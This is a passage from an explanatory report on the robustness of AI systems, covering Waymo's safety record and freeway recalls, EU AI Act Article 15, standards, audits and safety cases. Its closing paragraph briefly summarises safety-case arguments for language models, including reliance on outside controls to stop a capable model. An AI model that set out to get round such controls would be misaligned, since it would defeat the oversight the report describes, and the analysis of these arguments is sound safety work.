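| New version performs worse than the old one by more than the target allows | Rollback | New version passes the full set of release tests |
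| Serious injury from an unknown cause | Withdrawal | Review by people who did not build the system |
| Same failure after a fix | The next stricter response | Approval by someone outside the team that made the fix |

By the rule of three, 600 closures with no entries would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter at most one closure in 200. The operator of a busy fleet might still consider that too many, and would need 6,000 closures with no entries to show a rate of at most one in 2,000. Weeks without an incident are a poor substitute for this count, because the cars may have met few closures.

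### Waymo's record on surface streets

Withdrawal also has a cost if the system is safer than whatever replaces it, and Waymo has the strongest published case of this kind. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. It estimated that its service was preventing about 13 crashes with injuries every week. The September update on Waymo's safety website extended the record to 271.3 million miles by the end of June:

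| Crashes | Difference from human benchmark | Estimated number avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer | 87 |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of traffic volume in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Location matters because the serious-injury rate is about four times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one. The benchmark for all injuries includes an upward correction because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which if anything makes Waymo's advantage look smaller. Data on Waymo's crashes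 come from reports it must file with the federal regulator, whoever was at fault.

The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of three, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The interval doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, but they would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the true human rate were half the benchmark, the reduction would still be about 90%.

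Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but only about two would be expected there at the benchmark rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covering 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. In the September data, the figure is still 96% for intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes. In many of those, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from all companies,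 another vehicle struck the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car struck the vehicle ahead.

### Objections to the record

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles may be weak evidence about the present fleet. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both are right. The fleet drove about a fifth of its miles in the last three months of the record, but a dangerous fault in an update released last week would hardly affect a total built up over years.

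Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers, because a Waymo on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang found that 28% of the driverless cars' crashes in his severe category involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. It would be wrong to subtract that 42% from Waymo's advantage, because it concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo also points out that airbags open whether or not the car is empty, and its airbag figure is the same 82% reduction. Still, empty miles are extra traffic that a private car wouldn't create. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, an 82% reduction per mile would be a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger.

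Some critics want a stricter comparison because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo says nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. The data also don't allow a correction for the time of day. Reimer thinks matching human drivers is a reasonable start, but that a company that wants to expand should be "magnitudes safer".

Finally, most of this research comes from Waymo itself. Jang cites an outside study from 2026 in which Teoh and colleagues, using the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's definitions, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That category includes many minor crashes, so the result is consistent with the 95% figure, and it supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on surface streets.

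The record doesn't support any conclusion about freeways, because the benchmark excludes them and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The record also has too few miles to measure deaths separately, and it omits harm that happens without a crash, such as the delays to emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut.

### The freeway recalls

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. The trouble began the following April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo explains its June recall to the regulator, gives the events of the spring:

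| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits on freeway driving the next day |
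| 8 June | | Decision to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | | Software update for every car; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Another software change on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries into lanes closed with cones | Recall of 4,488 vehicles, filed on 19 November |

In the filing, Waymo attributes the May entries to software that sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. According to Sataua, freeway rides returned in late July. The filing dates the return of freeway driving a month earlier, and the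 most likely explanation is that the cars drove without passengers first.

The autumn figures come from the November recall notice, as quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and summarised by Rivers. The eight incidents seem to include three cars entering a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of the attempt spread widely.

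On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall, so its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. It said the closed-lane incidents covered by the recall had caused no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

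### Whether a good average excuses a recurring failure

Waymo has a serious case. Its cars have probably spared dozens of people from serious injury, and nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents. Human drivers also drive into work zones, but no one can correct them all within days, as Waymo can with its fleet. It also stopped freeway rides in states that had not asked it to. One could add that under a freeway ban, some of its passengers will travel on surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, and others will take the freeway with a human driver.

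The DMV acted because the problem kept recurring. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, cited repeated entries into active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" and said that similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo's cars had continued to enter these zones after the company made corrections. The workers there are on foot beside fast traffic, protected only by cones, and they get no benefit from a passenger's convenience. The order doesn't restrict Waymo on surface streets, where its evidence is good, and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

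The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, eleven entries without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as nearly one in four entries, or higher if several cars entered the same closure.

The DMV has the better argument, partly because Waymo's average leaves out freeways. Even an average that included them would help to decide only whether the service should exist, not whether it should include a dangerous condition that the company could remove. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year on city streets and causes 2 on freeways. Its overall record is excellent, with 98 injuries prevented, but it would prevent 100 if it stayed off freeways. The average would be a good defence of freeway driving only if the company couldn't stop it without losing the benefit on city streets.

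Freeway driving by Waymo's cars might do more good than harm. Suppose it prevents 5 ordinary injuries a year and causes 2 in work zones. A complete ban would then mean 3 more injuries a year, and the best policy would be to keep the cars away from work zones but allow them on the rest of the freeway. That requires Waymo to know where the work zones are, or its cars to recognise them, and this repeatedly failed. The whole freeway network was the smallest area that Waymo could reliably keep its cars out of. If Waymo can show that its cars reliably avoid closures, there will be little reason for a complete ban.

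### What the failed fixes show

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in April, with measures for closures and ramp signs, but in May its cars entered closed lanes by another route, between the cones in a neighbouring lane. The June update addressed that route, but closed-lane incidents occurred again in the autumn. Three days after the change of 6 November, three more cars entered closed lanes. Each correction may well have fixed the failure that prompted it, but the underlying task of recognising a closed lane however the road crew has marked it remained unsolved.

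The fixes could still have made the cars safer. The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but neither gives the number of entries per closure encountered. If the cars had met ten times as many closures in the autumn, their failure rate per closure would have fallen by about 90%. A regulator deciding whether a fix has worked should ask for that rate.

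In June, Waymo concluded from its tests that the cars were ready to return to freeways. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It uses its crash record only as a later check. The autumn incidents provided the same kind of check, and they showed that the safety case did not hold for closed lanes. That failure is a bigger concern than any single software fault because Waymo will use similar methods to judge the next fix.

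Another recall suggests that the problem is wider. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether that update failed, Claims Journal reported, and most of the violations came after the update. Many other fixes may have worked without making the news, so two failures don't establish how often Waymo's corrections fail. But they do justify stricter conditions for returning to service after a repeat failure, such as handling a minimum number of road closures correctly with a driver on board.

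### The organisation as part of the system

The people who investigate incidents, approve fixes and decide when cars return to the road also determine how robust the service is. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few serious errors, which they called high-reliability organisations. Dietterich drew lessons for AI from this research in a 2018 note, which AIhub published as *Robust human organizations* (2019). What led him to the subject was the case of the *Vincennes*, an American warship with an automated defence system, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner. The US Navy afterwards adopted many of the practices of high-reliability organisations.

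Dietterich's note lists five practices, from a 1999 review by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld:

1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff study every anomaly and near miss, and treat a lack of them as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People with different expertise offer competing explanations of the same event, and reviewers try to prove each other wrong.
3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing and whether its known inputs explain it.
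4. Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises, so that they can improvise together when the plan fails.
5. Flexible structure. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes to everyone who might understand it.

Parts of Waymo's response fit this description. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after the main Phoenix incidents and again the day after the Bay Area ones, although nothing in the filing suggests that anyone had been hurt. Reluctance to simplify is the practice most relevant to the failed fixes. "The car missed the sign" adequately explained what happened in April, but a reviewer whose job was to challenge that explanation might have asked how else a car could get into a closed lane, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Waymo did.

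Near misses are useful only if people report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to calculate failure rates, but they can reveal the causes of accidents before a fatal one happens. Driverless cars have no close equivalent. American rules require companies to report crashes, so the data omit cases where a car enters a work zone without hitting anything.

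The crash reports also have gaps, because the operators write them. Jang compared their narratives with other fields in the same reports. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the narrative didn't mention the injury. The language model he used to read the narratives tended to follow the operator's framing. In 26 crashes where the contact data showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, the model's reading matched the data in only seven. A regulator that uses AI to sort incident reports should therefore check the results against the raw data.

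Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. He gave the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. The same software could be acceptable where staff can check each alarm before anyone acts, as at an event, but dangerous where they can't, as when an officer wearing a body camera faces someone who may be armed.

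This research has well-known weaknesses. The studies covered organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations with bad records lacked the same practices. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents are inevitable, however good the management. In 1993 Scott Sagan documented a series of near misses with American nuclear weapons, in organisations that many people had considered models of reliability. The five practices are therefore more useful as questions for a company than as evidence that its system is safe.

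Dietterich also proposed letting the AI system itself halt operations, for example when it detects that the human team has become complacent. This could help in a hospital, where a tool might detect that nurses now accept every suggestion within a second. But this halting mechanism would need its own threshold and fallback, because a false alarm from a shared system could stop work at every hospital at once.

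## What laws, standards and auditors require

Waymo set its own tests for returning its cars to the freeway, and California intervened only after the cars had failed again. A law can instead require a company to show that its system is robust before release. The EU's AI Act is the broadest such law, and Article 15 is its main rule on robustness.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the Act turns some of its general ethical principles for AI into binding duties for high-risk systems. A language-model agent that handles refunds falls into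 neither high-risk group, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it, no matter how many customers depend on it.

The article has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full:

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life | Which level is appropriate |
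| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring these levels | What suppliers should do until they exist |
| 3 | Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in its instructions | Whether to report accuracy under changed conditions |
| 4 | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Which faults count, and how much resilience is possible |
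| 5 | Resilience to outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | How skilled and persistent an attacker to plan for |

Research papers sometimes number these duties differently from the adopted Act. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, cite the duty of resilience as paragraph 3 instead of paragraph 4.

Paragraph 4 covers faults in the system and its surroundings, especially those caused by interaction with people and other systems. It allows suppliers to achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans but doesn't require them. Its rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after release. A bank that retrains its credit model once a year and releases each version as a new product might argue that the rule doesn't cover it, although its data would contain the same feedback.

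Paragraph 5 lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It doesn't name prompt injection, which seems to fit the third category. Suppliers need specific defences against these attacks only "where appropriate".

The article's largest gap is that it sets no threshold for robustness. Suppose two triage tools each detect 93% of urgent cases on an ordinary day, but in a flu epidemic one falls to 91% and the other to 78%. Both suppliers could call their tool's robustness appropriate, and the article provides no way to decide whether they are right. It also doesn't specify how confident the tester must be, or how well the tool must work for the group it serves worst.

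Some of this vagueness is justified, because the article has to cover exam grading, border checks and medical software, and no single threshold could suit them all. The word "appropriate" also lets the requirement rise as the technology improves. Article 13 partly fills the gap by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness the supplier tested for and foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. A hospital could therefore compare the two tools before buying. A supplier that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. But to fine a supplier for poor robustness, an authority first has to show what level would have been appropriate.

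### The postponed dates

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates were moved mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

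A hospital's triage tool could belong to both groups, because Annex III lists emergency triage, and software that guides treatment is often a medical device. Under the Omnibus, such a tool must follow the assessment procedure in medical-device law. There is no matching rule for which of the new dates applies, so a careful supplier would plan for the earlier one.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If a supplier sells one copy of a credit-scoring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 15. The exemption ends when the supplier significantly changes the design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption avoids forcing companies to recertify everything at once, but it can also discourage repairs, because a supplier that redesigns a fragile model takes on the full set of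 duties, which a competitor avoids by leaving its own fragile model alone.

### What a harmonised standard does

The EU usually keeps its product laws general and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and reviews the result. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard is then "harmonised". Companies don't have to use a harmonised standard, but if they do, the law presumes that they comply. The Commission says public authorities then bear the burden of proving that a product does not comply. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, according to the Commission's formal request for the AI standards.

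The content of a robustness standard will matter more in practice than the wording of Article 15. A demanding standard would define "appropriate" precisely, while a lenient one would protect suppliers of fragile systems, because an authority would have to argue against a document the Commission had already approved.

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a supplier's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published its reference. A quality management system determines, for example, who approves a release and how staff handle complaints. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice a fragile model, but a company can follow all of them and still sell one. A buyer therefore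 can't tell from a company's compliance with EN 18286 how its product will perform in a flu epidemic.

### Where the robustness standard stands

In November 2025, the Luxembourg quality portal Portail Qualité published a plan that put accuracy and robustness in one draft European standard, prEN 18229-2. The comment period on an early version closed in January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 as a transparency standard and listed no European robustness standard. Robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN.

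| Subject | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public comment period ended in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Public comment period ended in October |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August; no draft listed |

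DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", though the abstract is about transparency. Buyers could mistake the draft dated January 2027 for the missing robustness standard.

The standard for the defences against attack in paragraph 5 is further along than standards for the rest of robustness. The cybersecurity draft, listed in Lithuania as LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026), was open for comment from May to July. For Part 5, the committee had about 16 months from the start of the project to December 2027 to write a draft, collect comments, hold a vote and get the Commission's approval. It might meet that date, but one delay has already moved the legal deadline.

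Without a standard, a supplier has to persuade the assessor that its own choice of tests and limits is appropriate. Some suppliers would also lose the easier option of assessing themselves. EU law allows this for certain products, such as toys, if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can assess itself only if standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, cover all the Act's technical requirements, including robustness.

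The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy standards, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. In November 2026 European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters for robustness because a limit on tolerated loss determines who bears the failures, and patients and pedestrians are less likely than suppliers to have an engineer on the committee.

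### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

Until Part 5 exists, suppliers can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which Europe adopted as a technical report in December 2023, gives an overview of existing methods, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 1 does not include a test for suppliers to pass. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods (mathematical proofs), according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*.

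Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the most useful to a hospital or a robotaxi company. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment follows a system through its life:

1. At the start, developers describe the changes that the system should withstand, including how strong they may be. They set thresholds and justify them in writing, or do so during design once they have a baseline.
2. Before release, they test each change separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations.
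3. At installation, they check whether new hardware has altered the results. A cheaper chip may round numbers more coarsely, for example.
4. In use, they regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, they test each update on both old and new data.

The draft also distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise and rare technical words are inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A buyer in Vienna can learn what to expect from a test on Austrian speakers, but the test doesn't mean that the product is suitable for those speakers.

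This is close to a procedure for writing and testing a robustness target. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the thresholds. A supplier that tolerates a 12-point loss and writes down a reason could satisfy the draft just as well as one that tolerates a 3-point loss. The series also covers only neural networks, and many clinical tools use simpler models, such as the first Epic sepsis model, which was a form of logistic regression. These documents are not harmonised standards under the AI Act, so following them creates no presumption of compliance, though the test results would still be useful evidence.

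### General standards or one for each sector

One argument for general standards is that they reduce costs, because a company that sells both a hiring tool and a medical tool can use one vocabulary, one set of records and one testing procedure for both. General standards also cover new uses for which no sector committee exists yet. If each sector had its own definition of robustness, a regulator comparing products from two sectors would first have to work out whether the word meant the same thing in both products' reports.

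Tamponi and colleagues accept the need for common terms but argue that suppliers cannot work out what to test from general standards alone. Their medical examples showed that two image classifiers of the same broad type can need entirely different tests. They also point out that the Commission had already asked the standards bodies for sector-specific specifications where appropriate. A supplier with only general guidance has to interpret it alone, and two suppliers of similar tools may interpret it so differently that nobody can compare their results.

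They propose two layers of standards. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Sector standards would identify the risks in one field, show at which stage of a system's life each risk arises, and help suppliers choose suitable methods. A public repository would hold these standards together with benchmarks, lessons from use and results from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems. Suppliers could propose new methods for the repository to keep it current between revisions of the standards.

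The proposal divides the work sensibly but leaves open who sets the pass mark. Suppliers also have an incentive to propose tests for the repository that their own products pass, so someone independent would need to vet each proposal and look for missing tests. Sector committees would need time too, and the general standard is already late.

Since July, EU law has moved towards regulating AI through sector rules. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and a sector's own law. It also lets the Commission limit the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, where the sector's law gives equal or better protection. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

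As a sensible compromise, the general standard could require a complete target, with a numerical limit for every listed change, and each sector could set minimum values for those limits. The general standard could then apply at once. Where a sector had set no minimum, the supplier would have to publish and defend its own limit.

### Automated driving

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which are among the products whose own laws will incorporate the AI Act's requirements later. But the EU has had more concrete rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022. They include an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may propose another measure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this figure would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need just over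 two years. No company could verify the figure before launch by driving alone, so it works better as a goal for the whole body of evidence than as a test.

Rules for specific situations are easier to enforce. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its original version defines when the system must avoid a car that cuts in at a lower, steady speed:

time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

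Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second every second, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h. Then v is 5.6, the limit is 0.81 seconds, and the gap is about 4.5 metres. If the gap is larger, and the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, a collision is a failure. Engineers who disagree about the result can check it by measurement. The regulation also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for example by slowing down. NHTSA is now investigating this ability in Tesla's software.

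A formula like this works for one manoeuvre on one type of road. For driverless cars in general, the UN has drafted a broader regulation based on the standard of a careful and competent driver. Manufacturers would have to pass an audit of how they manage safety, submit a safety case, complete track and road tests, and report on their cars' performance in use. The UN's forum for vehicle rules had scheduled its vote for June 2026. Under the treaty behind these regulations, member countries then have six months to object, so even on that timetable the regulation would not take effect before 2027. In the United States, which isn't part of that treaty, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the national regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

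### Medical devices

Medical device rules rely less on named scenarios and more on evidence from patients. European law requires a clinical evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. For devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body must also review the evidence. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a government has authorised to check products.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to read them. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Their goals, set in advance, were to detect 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear 82.5% of the others. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It also gave a result for 96.1% of patients, so its accuracy did not come from leaving out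 difficult images.

This trial would still have fallen short under the rules of the triage target. The measured detection rate exceeded the 85% goal, but its 95% confidence interval began at 81.8%, so the true rate could be below 85%. Ten sites are also a limited sample, given how much the Epic sepsis model's scores varied between hospitals. IDx-DR faced an unusually strict test because it was a new type of device. Most AI devices reach the American market based on their similarity to an approved device, often without a trial of this kind.

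The FDA lets a supplier submit a plan for future updates to its model. The plan lists the changes the supplier expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new application. This is useful because it sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version's results.

Driving rules are a better model than medical rules for naming disturbances and specifying a fallback, because engineers can calculate a stopping distance. Medical rules are better for showing that a tool works on the people it will serve. A triage tool needs both kinds of evidence, but approval under either set of rules may rest mostly on one kind.

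### How an auditor judges a robustness claim

Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions, while an auditor decides whether all the evidence together supports a particular claim. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, the law can require an outside auditor, called a notified body, only for biometric systems such as face recognition, so suppliers of hiring and credit tools will assess their own products.

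Suppose the supplier of the triage tool claims that it loses at most 3 points when it moves to a second hospital. The auditor first checks that the claim names a version, a measure and a condition. If the supplier tested version 2 but is selling version 3, the results may not apply.

Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions among components, so an auditor who examined only the model can't draw a conclusion about the system. For example, the software that copies a nurse's notes into the model may drop a temperature reading, and a test of the model alone doesn't cover that software.

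The auditor then compares the evidence with criteria that the hospital fixed beforehand. Say the tool detected 372 of 400 urgent cases at the first hospital (93%) and 364 of 400 at the second (91%). The measured loss is 2 points, but with so few cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the loss is about 5.2 points. The auditor should report that the evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, which doesn't mean the claim is false. If the measured loss stayed at 2 points, the supplier would need about 4,000 urgent cases from each hospital to support its claim.

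An auditor's access limits what they can find. An auditor who can only send queries might never learn that the supplier used the same 400 cases to choose between versions, though they could find out in an afternoon if they could also read the development records. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor was allowed to see.

Finally, the audit's conclusion needs an expiry date, because the evidence goes out of date when the model, the data it receives or the conditions of use change. The hospital could treat the audit as valid until a year has passed, the supplier issues a new version or the second hospital replaces its monitors, whichever comes first.

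Owotogbe and colleagues have compiled the fullest list so far of what an auditing framework should support. They derived 43 requirements from their 74 studies, and their 128 practitioners rated each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". The practitioners also suggested a requirement, missing from the literature, about components that outside suppliers control. This requirement would matter to a hospital whose tool depends on another company's language model, because that model may change without notice.

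The list is a good way to find gaps in an audit plan, but nobody has yet tried it in real audits, so there is no evidence that it helps auditors catch fragile systems more often. High agreement is also easy to get when a survey asks about reasonable requirements one at a time. It would be harder for respondents to agree on which ten of the 44 to keep if the budget couldn't cover them all.

### Safety cases and how they mislead

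A safety case puts the claims and evidence into a single argument. The top claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe on California's freeways", depends on other claims, for instance that the cars recognise closed lanes however a road crew marks them, that a car that misses the signs slows down in time, and that staff can halt the fleet within minutes. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as simulations, drives with a person at the wheel, or drills. Unlike a pile of test reports, a safety case lets a reviewer see which result supports which claim and find any claim that has no evidence.

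Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits new technology because the company has to explain why its own design is safe, so regulators don't have to write a rule for every design.

The main danger of a safety case is that the people who write it know the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A robotaxi company could easily make the same mistake by assuming that its cars are safe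 on freeways because they have an excellent record on city streets.

A long argument can also look stronger than it is. Suppose the top claim needs ten others to be true, and that each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

A reviewer who checks each claim separately would find them all well supported and might approve a safety case that has a 40% chance of containing a false claim. Missing claims are worse because they aren't in the diagram, so nobody checks them. If nobody thought of cars driving between the cones into a closed lane, the case can look complete and still fail, as Waymo's did for closed lanes.

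One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the case against release, with the same access to data as the authors. Another is to specify, for each claim, measurements in use that would show it to be false. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for such measurements. For the claim about closed lanes, a single entry into a closed lane might be enough to reopen the argument, even if nobody was hurt. The standard sets no minimum level for the product's performance, so a regulator that accepts a safety case still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

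Developers of language models have begun to use safety cases too. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described several arguments that a developer could make in such a case. The developer might argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted to behave well despite its abilities. The argument from inability is probably the easiest to test, but it becomes outdated soonest, because a more capable model may be able to do what its predecessor could not.
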